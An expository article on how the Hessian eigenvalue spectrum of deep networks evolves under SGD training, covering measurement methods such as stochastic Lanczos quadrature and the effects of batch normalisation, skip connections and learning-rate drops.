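# How the Hessian spectrum of deep networks changes during SGD training, and how batch normalisation, skip connections and learning-rate drops affect it

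## The Hessian, its spectrum and the training choices that change it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Each setting of the weights has its own loss, so the loss forms a surface over the space of all weights. The Hessian is the matrix that describes how this surface curves in every direction at the current weights, and its eigenvalues make up its spectrum. Researchers have studied how the spectrum changes during training and which design choices alter it, focusing most on batch normalisation, skip connections and cuts in the learning rate.

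### Loss, gradient and step

The loss over N training examples is the average L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where θ is the list of all n weights and ℓᵢ is the error on example i. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

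On a large dataset, computing the exact gradient requires a pass over every example for a single step. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random subset at each step, the mini-batch, often of 128 examples, and uses the average gradient over it. This estimate is correct on average but noisy in any one step. Image classifiers are usually trained with momentum as well. The optimiser keeps a vector v, updates it as v ← 0.9v + g with each new mini-batch gradient g, and moves the weights by −ηv, where η is the learning rate. This makes the steps larger along directions on which successive gradients agree.

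### Curvature with two weights, and with millions

The Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. An eigenvector q of H is a direction that H only scales, Hq = λq, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along q. The loss curves upwards along q if λ is positive, curves downwards if λ is negative, and has no curvature if λ is zero.

For a network with only two weights, a and b, and the loss L = ½(100a² + b²), the gradient is (100a, b) and the Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1, with eigenvectors along the a and b axes. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. At η = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, while b shrinks by one per cent per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Raising η to 0.021 makes b shrink faster, but it multiplies a by −1.1 at each step,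 so a overshoots zero by more each time and the loss diverges. The large eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the small one determines how long training takes within that limit. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so this picture holds only near a given point, but most arguments about curvature and training speed start from it.

A small image classifier such as ResNet-32 has about 460,000 weights, so its Hessian has 460,000 eigenvalues and over 200 billion entries. There are too many eigenvalues to inspect one by one, so researchers plot the spectral density, φ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(t − λᵢ), where δ is an infinitely narrow spike. This is in effect a histogram showing what share of the eigenvalues lies near each value t. In trained networks, the great majority are close to zero and form the bulk. The few large ones well separated from the bulk are the outliers. Researchers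 also often use two summary numbers. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the full training data, and the trace is the sum of all eigenvalues. In the two-weight example they are 100 and 101, but in a large network they can differ widely, since a million tiny eigenvalues may add up to more than one big one.

### Two sources of curvature

The weights determine the network's outputs and the outputs determine the loss. Differentiating twice through this chain splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R:

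G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Aᵢ Jᵢ

R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

Here fₖ(xᵢ) is the output for class k on example i, Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, Aᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and rᵢₖ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output k. The Gauss-Newton term G measures how much the outputs change when the weights change, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The remainder term R measures the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights, weighted by the network's remaining errors. With the usual losses, Aᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and any negative eigenvalue of H must come from R. If the network fitted every example perfectly, each rᵢₖ would be zero and so would R.

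In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) argued for dropping R late in training, assuming that the remaining errors and the curvature of the outputs are uncorrelated and average out. For a network with one output, G is a sum of N rank-one matrices, so when the n weights outnumber the N examples, at least n − N of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, which would account for much of the bulk.

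Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, computed the spectra of both terms for VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights and no skip connections. R was never negligible next to G and was sometimes the larger of the two. (Papyan writes the remainder, R here, as H.) Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, notes that the large cluster near zero persists when the examples far outnumber the weights, so the count n − N cannot explain it in that case. The split of H into G and R is exact, but replacing H by G is an approximation that needs checking for each network.

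### The three training choices

Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. For each activation x, it takes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current mini-batch, computes x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and outputs γx̂ + β. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, so the layer can still undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs when earlier layers change. They argued that this shift forced designers to use low learning rates and careful initial weights. With batch normalisation, their image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. The method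 also affects curvature measurements. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by ten leaves the loss unchanged (ignoring ε), because the normalisation cancels the factor, but it divides the gradient for those weights by ten and the curvature by a hundred. Raw eigenvalues from networks with and without batch normalisation are therefore not directly comparable.

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, y = F(x) + x, where F stands for the layers inside the block. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this form because adding layers to plain networks had begun to increase their error. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled training photographs, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54 per cent, against 27.94 per cent for 18 layers. Overfitting could not explain the difference, because the deeper network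 also had a higher error on the training images. In principle, it could have matched the shallower one if some of its layers had learned the same function and the rest had passed their input on unchanged, but SGD did not find that solution. With a skip connection, a block passes its input on unchanged when F is zero, which is presumably easier to learn. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer error to 25.03 per cent, but the 18-layer error only to 27.88 per cent. In its basic form the connection has no weights of its own, so networks with and without it can be compared at the same number of weights.

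A learning-rate drop is a sudden cut in η partway through training; learning-rate decay is the gradual version, though many authors use "decay" for both. He and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for 64,000 steps, starting with η at 0.1 and dividing it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. The standard explanation for cutting η is that, at a fixed learning rate, noise in the mini-batch gradients keeps the weights jittering around the bottom of a valley, and a larger η leaves more excess loss. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) simulates 10,000 SGD runs on a function with four local minima. With a large rate, SGD explores quickly and escapes bad minima but ends at a higher average loss, hence the advice to start high and cut η near a minimum. In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019), You, Wang and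 colleagues doubt that this explanation is complete. They argue that a large initial rate keeps the network from memorising noisy data, and that lowering it later helps the network learn complex patterns.

### From 18 weights to tens of millions

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians before, during and after training, which was feasible only for very small networks. Their simplest experiment used networks with 18 to 434 weights, trained on two clouds of points in the plane centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At every network size, the two largest eigenvalues were separated from the rest after training, and adding weights only added eigenvalues at and near zero. Widening the clouds until they overlapped increased the top two eigenvalues by more than the variation across about 5,000 random starting points could explain. The researchers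 concluded that the bulk of the spectrum depends on the size of the network and the outliers on the data. Small negative eigenvalues remained after training, so it had not strictly reached a minimum.

The following year Sagun and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, one class per cluster, on networks of 4,022 to 5,510 weights. Their work is the source of the often-repeated rule that there are about as many outliers as classes, though their results fit it only loosely. Some later papers give the rule as the number of classes minus one. Sagun and colleagues counted outliers by the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, by the largest ratio between them, and by a threshold placed at the bend in the plot. For networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero, at least one of the three counts usually came within one of the number of classes, but the others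 could be far off. For one ReLU network with ten classes, none of the counts was that close; they were 2, 14 and 15. For networks with the smoother tanh activation the rule mostly failed; with 20 classes the gap and ratio methods found 3 and 4 outliers.

The same study also used MNIST handwritten digits, with 10 to 70 hidden units. The large eigenvalues kept the same pattern as the network grew. The biggest of these models had only tens of thousands of weights, and Papyan called it "highly unclear" whether the findings would hold for networks thousands of times larger.

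Computing the full Hessian spectrum of a large network took too much computation, but a method from numerical analysis made it possible to estimate the spectral density without forming the matrix. Papyan used such a method on VGG11 with several image datasets and again saw a bulk with outliers. At about the same time, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, measured the spectra of ResNets and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Apart from ResNet-32, all their models had at least ten million weights. They also tracked the spectrum at closely spaced points during training and compared networks with and without particular components.

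### What people expected to find

When these measurements were published, one of several common beliefs about curvature was that batch normalisation smooths the loss. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) challenged the original explanation, that batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They injected random noise after the normalisation layers of a VGG network, which made its layer inputs less stable than those of a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained nearly as well as it had without the noise. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the gradient change more slowly from point to point, so that longer steps are safe. This is a claim about the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, but their evidence came mostly from probing the loss along the gradient direction and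 from theorems about one layer at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such theorems bound blocks on the diagonal of H and imply nothing directly about H as a whole.

The evidence on skip connections was largely pictorial. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) plotted the loss over a plane spanned by two random directions in weight space, rescaled to match the size of the network's filters. Deep networks without skip connections gave jagged, chaotic surfaces, and the same networks with them gave smooth bowls. The paper concluded that skip connections "promote flat minimizers". But such plots can easily miss a handful of outliers among hundreds of thousands of eigenvalues, because the curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of all the eigenvalues.

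Lower learning rates were believed to lead to sharper minima, and a formula supported this. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, modelled SGD near a minimum as a noisy process in a quadratic bowl and derived an expected loss of (η/4S) × trace(H), where η is the learning rate and S is the mini-batch size. Among minima with the same expected loss, a smaller ratio η/S therefore goes with a larger trace. The derivation assumes that the loss at the minimum is zero and that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. Their experiments agreed with the formula. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, higher ratios went with a smaller largest eigenvalue. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, later tested the relation numerically and found that it may not hold beyond the special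 case considered in the 2017 paper.

Those Fashion-MNIST results compare the end points of separate runs, whereas a learning-rate drop shortens the steps of a single network already well into training. Ghorbani and colleagues took the belief to apply here too, which would mean that the large eigenvalues grow after the drop. Comparing spectra from just before and just after the drop can test this.

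## How the spectrum of a large network is measured

The Hessian of ResNet-32, which has 460,000 weights, would fill about 850 gigabytes in single precision. A standard eigenvalue routine, whose work grows with the cube of the matrix size, would need around 10¹⁷ operations. For an ImageNet ResNet-18, with over 11 million weights, the matrix would take up nearly 500 terabytes. Practical methods therefore never form the full matrix. They use Hessian-vector products, which multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector.

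### Multiplying by a matrix without forming it

For a fixed vector v, the dot product of the gradient with v is a single number that depends on the weights. Differentiating that number gives

∇(∇L · v) = Hv,

because v does not change with the weights. In the two-weight example, where L = ½(100a² + b²), the dot product is 100av₁ + bv₂. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are 100v₁ and v₂, which is Hv. Barak Pearlmutter published this trick for neural networks in 1994. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, can carry out the second differentiation too, and *Taming Curvature* (2026) puts the total cost at roughly two backward passes. A product with the full-data Hessian takes a pass over every training example, with the results from successive mini-batches added up. Recovering the whole matrix this way would take one product per weight, so the methods are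 useful only because they need far fewer products than that.

Models too large for one processor add a complication, since their weights lie in pieces on many machines and differentiating twice would normally mean gathering them. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, replace the second differentiation with a difference of two ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

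The step ε must be small enough that the curvature barely changes between the two points, but large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² they disappeared, and the result looked like the spectrum of a random matrix. The method has been used on an open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, but with only ten steps of the algorithm described next, which gives a coarse estimate of the spectrum.

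### From random vectors to a density

Ghorbani and colleagues used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a combination of random sampling and a numerical integration method from 1969. It starts by blurring the spectral density, replacing the infinitely narrow spike at each eigenvalue with a Gaussian bump f of variance σ²:

φ_σ(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(λᵢ; t, σ²)

The next ingredient is a random probe, a vector v whose n entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Let cᵢ be the component of v along the i-th eigenvector of H, and let f(H) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as H but with eigenvalues f(λᵢ; t, σ²). Then

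vᵀf(H)v = Σᵢ cᵢ² f(λᵢ; t, σ²)

Each cᵢ² equals 1/n on average, so the expected value of this quantity over probes is φ_σ(t). But the sum still contains all n unknown eigenvalues, so the Lanczos algorithm replaces it with a sum of m terms, where m is typically about a hundred.

The algorithm sets u₁ = v/‖v‖ and then repeats four operations for j = 1, 2, …, m:

1. Compute z = Huⱼ, the only operation that touches the training data.
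2. Record αⱼ = uⱼᵀz.
3. Subtract from z its components along u₁, …, uⱼ.
4. Record βⱼ = ‖z‖ and set uⱼ₊₁ = z/βⱼ.

The recorded numbers form an m × m matrix T, with the α's on the diagonal, the β's immediately above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is called tridiagonal, and a computer can find the eigenvalues of a small one almost instantly. These eigenvalues, ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, are the nodes, the places on the axis where the estimate puts its density. The weight ωᵢ of each node is the square of the first component of the corresponding eigenvector of T. The estimate from one probe is

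φ̂(t) = Σᵢ ωᵢ f(ℓᵢ; t, σ²)

and the final curve is the average over k probes.

The two-weight Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1. If the probe is v = (1, 1)/√2, the first step gives α₁ = 50.5 and β₁ = 49.5, and the second gives α₂ = 50.5. T then has eigenvalues 100 and 1, each with weight ½, so the estimate is exact. The probe v = (0.6, 0.8) gives the same eigenvalues but weights of 0.36 and 0.64. This error comes from the choice of probe, and averaging over random probes removes it.

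In a real network m is far smaller than n, so the nodes cannot match all the eigenvalues. The estimate still works because these nodes and weights give the exact sum when f is any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, and a polynomial of high enough degree comes very close to a Gaussian bump. The error shrinks exponentially as m grows, though more slowly for narrower bumps.

### How accurate the estimate is

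Ghorbani and colleagues tested the procedure on a network small enough for its spectrum to be computed exactly, with one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 weights, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They used 90 Lanczos steps, ten probes and σ² = 10⁻⁵. The area between the estimated curve and the exact smoothed curve (the L1 error) was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. For a given probe, the estimate after 80 steps already matched the exact value to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of double-precision arithmetic, so almost all the error must have come from the randomness of the probes.

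The L1 error is a poor check on the outliers, though. Ten outliers among 15,910 eigenvalues account for about 0.0006 of the area under the density curve, so an estimate could miss them all and still have nearly the same error. A separate comparison over the range above 0.4, where this network's outliers lay, is better evidence, and the estimated curve showed them there.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the positions of outlier eigenvalues more accurately than the heights of their peaks. Each probe vector weights an isolated eigenvalue by a single random number, cᵢ², the squared component of the probe along the corresponding eigenvector. Even when averaged over ten Gaussian probes, this weight has a standard deviation of about 45 per cent of the true value, so the height of a peak is not a reliable measure of how many outliers lie there. In the bulk, this noise averages out over thousands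 of neighbouring eigenvalues.

A competing method approximates the Gaussian bump by a Chebyshev polynomial chosen in advance. Given as many Hessian-vector products as Lanczos on the same MNIST network, it produced artefacts that masked almost all the detail in the spectrum. Papyan also tried a polynomial method of this family and found it "temperamental and problematic". These tests support the choice of Lanczos, but the only neural network tested whose exact spectrum was known was small and fully connected. No exact spectrum is available for a ResNet.

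### What a spectrum costs, and a cheaper variant

Running ninety steps for each of ten probes takes 900 Hessian-vector products over the full dataset. Each product takes two gradient passes, so the total is 1,800 passes over the data. The CIFAR-10 training schedule of He and colleagues runs for 64,000 steps with mini-batches of 128, which is about 164 passes over 50,000 images. Measuring the spectrum of one checkpoint, or saved set of weights, with ten probes therefore takes several times as much computation as the training run.

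On ten GPUs, Ghorbani and colleagues needed about an hour for 90 Lanczos steps on a CIFAR-10 network and about 20 hours for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Inception V3, their largest network at 27 million weights, took about three days. For ResNet-18, one probe took about half as long as training the model, so ten probes would take about as long as five training runs. Larger networks need fewer probes, because the error bound for the smoothed density depends on the number of probes multiplied by the number of weights.

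Reorthogonalisation, the third operation in the loop, also takes a lot of memory, because it requires all earlier vectors u₁, …, uⱼ, each as large as the network. For the VGG11 that Papyan studied, with 28 million weights, 90 such vectors take up about 10 gigabytes. In exact arithmetic most of this work would be unnecessary, because z would already be at right angles to all but the last two vectors. With rounding errors, z drifts back towards directions that the algorithm has already found. Papyan accepts the drift and keeps only three vectors, which let him run the measurements on a single GPU. He also stated that reorthogonalisation multiplies the runtime by m, which seems too high, since the extra arithmetic does not involve the training data. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev found that a short Lanczos run with reorthogonalisation took only about 1.8 per cent longer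 than the products alone.

Papyan's shortcut can produce "ghost" eigenvalues, extra copies of an eigenvalue that H has only once. They had little effect on the estimated density in his tests on synthetic matrices with known spectra. But they can distort a count of outliers, or an estimate of the tenth-largest eigenvalue, taken directly from the nodes.

Papyan therefore extracts the outliers separately, by subspace iteration. He starts with as many random vectors as there are classes, multiplies them by H, makes them perpendicular to one another, and repeats this 128 times. He then removes these directions from H and runs Lanczos on what is left. This locates the outliers precisely and resolves the bulk more finely, since the nodes no longer cover the wide gap between the two. For ten classes the extraction takes 1,280 products, ten times as many as his 128 Lanczos steps. Because he fixes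 the number of directions beforehand, the extraction cannot by itself confirm that the number of outliers equals the number of classes.

Much later work uses ready-made software. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) released *PyHessian*, an open-source package that computes the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, trace and full eigenvalue density, and used it to study batch normalisation and skip connections. The *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) is an alternative that runs Lanczos from a single random vector.

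### Measuring only the sharpness or the trace

Many studies measure only one number per checkpoint, which takes much less compute than estimating the full spectrum. They usually measure sharpness by power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector y and repeatedly replaces it with Hy/‖Hy‖. Each multiplication by H scales the component of y along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so y gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. The product yᵀHy then gives that eigenvalue.

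Power iteration starts slowly in high dimensions because a random vector's component along the top eigenvector is only about 1/√n of its length, or 0.0015 for ResNet-32. Convergence is also slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, although the estimate then lies between them and cannot be far off. The error can be more serious when a negative eigenvalue is larger in size than any positive one, because power iteration then converges to the negative one. Even when the method works, it gives no information about the other eigenvalues, so a network with a sharpness of 100 could have one large eigenvalue or fifty.

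For the trace, Hutchinson's estimator uses probes whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product of two different entries averages zero, and the square of any entry is 1, so

E[vᵀHv] = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = trace(H)

Each probe takes one Hessian-vector product. The calculation is closely related to Lanczos, whose first recorded number, α₁, gives an estimate of the trace when multiplied by n. In the two-weight example, this is 2 × 50.5 = 101. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relative error from one probe falls as 1/√n if the average eigenvalue and the average squared eigenvalue stay the same as the network grows.

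The trace does not show how the eigenvalues are distributed. Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, so a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and −99 has the same trace as one with 1 and 0. The trace may also rise because a few outliers grow or because the whole bulk shifts slightly. Yao and colleagues also compute the spectral density because neither the top eigenvalue nor the trace gives this detail.

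*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), for example, uses 15 power-iteration steps and ten Hutchinson probes on language models. It measures on held-out validation text, so the top eigenvalue it reports is not the sharpness of the training loss. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), even measuring sharpness directly takes too much compute to track large models throughout training. The paper instead uses "critical sharpness", which needs fewer than ten forward passes once the optimiser's update direction is known. This made measurements possible on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but critical sharpness depends on a single direction, so it cannot show how many outliers the spectrum has.

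### How much data the measurement uses

Running any of these methods on a sample of the training data takes less compute but biases the result. The full-data Hessian is the average of the Hessians of its mini-batches (leaving batch normalisation aside), and the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices cannot exceed the average of their largest eigenvalues. A smaller sample therefore gives a larger top eigenvalue on average. By the same reasoning, it also makes the most negative eigenvalue more negative on average.

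Measuring the Hessian on a small batch instead of the full training set can make its extreme eigenvalues much larger in magnitude. Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, measured a VGG-16 without batch normalisation after 200 passes over CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The largest eigenvalue was 11.41 on all 50,000 training images and 80.15 on a batch of 128. The most negative eigenvalue was −0.43 on the full set and −4.66 on the batch.

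Granziol models the batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random matrix. For batch size B, he sets b = B/(1 − B/N) and s = τ√(n/b), where τ is the typical variation of a Hessian entry from one example to the next. A top eigenvalue λ of the full Hessian then becomes

λ′ = λ + s²/λ if λ > s, and λ′ = 2s otherwise.

When λ is well above s, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/b, and beyond some batch size more data barely changes the result. However, the formula does not fit both VGG-16 figures. A rise from 11.41 to 80.15 requires 2s to be about 80. The noise in this model is symmetric around zero, so the lowest eigenvalue should then be near −80. Granziol also derived a version with multiplicative noise for the Gauss-Newton term and found that it fitted the top eigenvalues better. The direction of the bias is clear, but using a formula to correct a subsampled measurement is risky.

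Results on how sample size affects the measured spectra of language models are mixed. Finzi and colleagues compared spectra of Pythia-70M on 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the Pile, the text collection used to train it. The largest eigenvalue and the share of the spectral density below zero both rose as the sample shrank. Changing the random probe made almost no difference, so extra probes would not have removed the bias. Granziol and Juarev enlarged their sample for Pythia-160M 30-fold, from about 1,000 text examples, and found no meaningful change. Their smaller sample may already have been large enough for the bias not to matter. A study that uses a subsample can check whether it is large enough by doubling it and seeing if the spectrum changes.

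The matrix also has to stay the same throughout a Lanczos run, because if each step draws new data, the recorded numbers do not come from a single Hessian. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) fixes one mini-batch for each run, changes it only between runs and averages the resulting densities. This is sound, but the average describes typical mini-batch Hessians, whose top eigenvalues are larger than those of the full-data Hessian, and averaging over more mini-batches does not remove the difference. Ghorbani and colleagues used all the data and removed every other source of randomness, including random image changes and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also summed the products in double precision.

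### Batch statistics, smoothing and scale

With batch normalisation, the loss on one image depends on the other images in its mini-batch. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore define the full loss as the average over a fixed set of mini-batches, so reshuffling the data changes the Hessian slightly. Using population statistics, the means and variances for the whole dataset, changes it more. After training, these are usually stored numbers, which differentiation treats as constants, whereas mini-batch means and variances change with the weights and so contribute to the curvature. Because the same weights can have two quite different Hessians, anyone comparing papers needs to check which one was measured in each.

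The smoothing width matters most near zero, where nearly all the eigenvalues are. A Gaussian bump centred exactly at zero puts half its area on the negative side, so a smoothed curve can show negative curvature that the network does not have. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore sets a threshold at 10⁻³ of the largest eigenvalue when it measures the negative share. But if the top eigenvalue grows while the rest of the spectrum stays the same, the threshold grows too and the negative share falls. Papyan rescales the spectrum to run from −1 to 1, then sets the width according to the number of Lanczos steps. At his settings σ is about 0.005 on that scale, so if a network has very large outliers, its bulk is much blurrier in the original units.

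Published spectra nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, because an outlier accounts for only 1/n of the area and would be invisible on a linear one. This makes rare eigenvalues look much more common than they are. A logarithmic horizontal axis separates the tiny eigenvalues inside the bulk, but Papyan needed 2,048 Lanczos steps to estimate a density on that scale, compared with 128 on a linear scale. He still attributes one apparent gap in his plots, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, to too few steps. Taking the logarithm of the eigenvalues' absolute values, as he does for R, also hides their signs.

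Two spectra may need rescaling before they are compared, particularly when only one network has batch normalisation. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue. They also track the outlier ratio, λ₁/λ_K, where K is the number of classes. Multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant changes neither measure. Neither corrects for layers whose weights have grown by different amounts. When the researchers tried normalising individual weight matrices and filters, some components of the gradient became very large. Rescaling also discards the absolute size of the curvature. With ten classes, a network whose largest and tenth-largest eigenvalues are 50 and 5 has the same outlier ratio as one with 500 and 50, but the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent is only a tenth as large for the second.

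## What the spectrum does in ordinary training runs

Several groups have measured the spectrum at intervals during training without altering the network or its schedule. These measurements show when the spectrum changes and what it looks like at the end of training. They are weaker evidence about what causes the changes, because the weights, the loss and often the learning rate all change at the same time.

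### Networks and schedules

Most of Ghorbani and colleagues' published curves come from ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They trained the network's 460,000 weights with momentum on mini-batches of 128 images, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 steps. It classified about 85 per cent of the validation images correctly, or 92 per cent with data augmentation. They also trained a VGG-11 with over ten million weights at a constant rate of 0.1, which reached 81 per cent. They report that VGG networks gave the same results as the ResNets, which they plotted for consistency.

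The main ImageNet network was ResNet-18, with over 11 million weights. Fifty GPUs updated the weights without waiting for one another, using mini-batches of 32 and a learning rate that decayed smoothly from 0.045. Validation accuracy reached 71.9 per cent. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 runs differ in network, batch size and learning-rate schedule as well as data.

In the CIFAR-10 runs, Ghorbani and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.1, which matters for whether training ends at a minimum. With ordinary labels, a network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes, so overconfident outputs raise the loss. The lowest possible loss is then about 0.5 instead of zero,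 and the network can reach it with finite weights.

### The first 400 steps

At the random starting weights, large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum of ResNet-32. By step 400 they have disappeared, and the spectrum has roughly the shape it keeps for the rest of training. At 128 images per step, 400 steps is about one pass over CIFAR-10 and less than half a per cent of the run. The change may happen even sooner, because the researchers did not look for the earliest step at which it was complete. They saw the same change on ImageNet. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun had already noticed that small networks lacked large negative eigenvalues after training, but the closely spaced measurements on ResNet-32 showed that these eigenvalues disappear at the start of training.

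Ghorbani and colleagues offer no mechanism, but a quadratic loss shows why strong negative curvature should not last long. Along a direction with curvature −1, each gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weights' distance from the top of the ridge by 1.1. Fifty steps multiply it by about 117, and momentum speeds this up. Even if the weights start exactly on the ridge, mini-batch noise would soon push them off it. They then move away until the loss stops curving downwards. A real loss can't fall for ever, so it must eventually level off or turn upwards.

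In the split H = G + R, negative eigenvalues come only from the remainder term R, so they can disappear either because R shrinks or because the Gauss-Newton term G grows large enough to outweigh it. Measuring H alone cannot distinguish between these causes. In either case, a spectrum measured at initialisation is a poor guide to the curvature during the other 99 per cent of training.

### Nearly all directions are flat

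From then on, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues lie close to zero. That leaves at most 46 of the 460,000 eigenvalues in ResNet-32 and about 1,100 of the 11 million in ResNet-18. These limits are consistent with the rule that there are about as many outliers as classes, which would give ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, but they don't confirm it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the appearance of outliers depends strongly on whether the network has batch normalisation.

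They do not say what counts as close to zero. Their smoothing has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so their curves cannot separate an eigenvalue of 0.001 from one that is exactly zero. The 99.99 per cent figure therefore describes how the plots look at that resolution, not what share of directions have no curvature. They see the result as consistent with the idea that the loss surface has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the loss depends strongly on only a few combinations of weights.

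The Hessian can change while its spectrum keeps the same shape, because its eigenvectors can rotate. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using a version with 3.3 million weights. They trained it with RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The largest positive eigenvalues eventually stabilised on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the most negative eigenvalue behaved differently on the two datasets.

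Alain and colleagues then took the top eigenvector v at one moment t₀ and computed vᵀH(t)v, the curvature along that fixed direction, at all other moments t over 10,000 steps. For eigenvectors taken at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, this curvature followed the same trend as the top eigenvalue, so the steepest direction stayed steep throughout. Negative curvature was much less persistent. Along the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500, the curvature was positive at many other times. They picked these plots by hand but call them representative. Their learning rate also fell by a quarter with each pass over the data, so smaller steps may explain some of the stability late in training.

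The outliers can also grow while the overall shape of the spectrum stays steady. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes runs that use the exact gradient over the full dataset instead of mini-batches. In these runs, each of the top six eigenvalues rises and then levels off at a value related to the learning rate. Six eigenvalues out of hundreds of thousands can multiply in size without visibly changing the bulk.

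### Whether training ends at a minimum

A local minimum has zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues, so a single negative eigenvalue shows that training has not reached one. Sagun and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in their small networks long after the loss had stopped improving. These were orders of magnitude smaller in magnitude than the large positive eigenvalues, and their percentage of the spectrum stayed about the same as the network grew. A reader could conclude that training gets close enough to a minimum for practical purposes.

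Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. They measured each side of the final spectrum by its L1 energy, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, and its L2 energy, the sum of their squares, which gives large eigenvalues more weight.

| Run | Measure | Negative eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L1 energy | 0.434 | 0.449 | 49% |
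| ImageNet | L2 energy | 0.025 | 0.036 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 energy | 0.025 | 0.179 | 12% |

At the end of training on ImageNet, the Hessian has about as much negative curvature as positive curvature. The two nearly cancel in the trace, which is less than two per cent of their combined magnitude.

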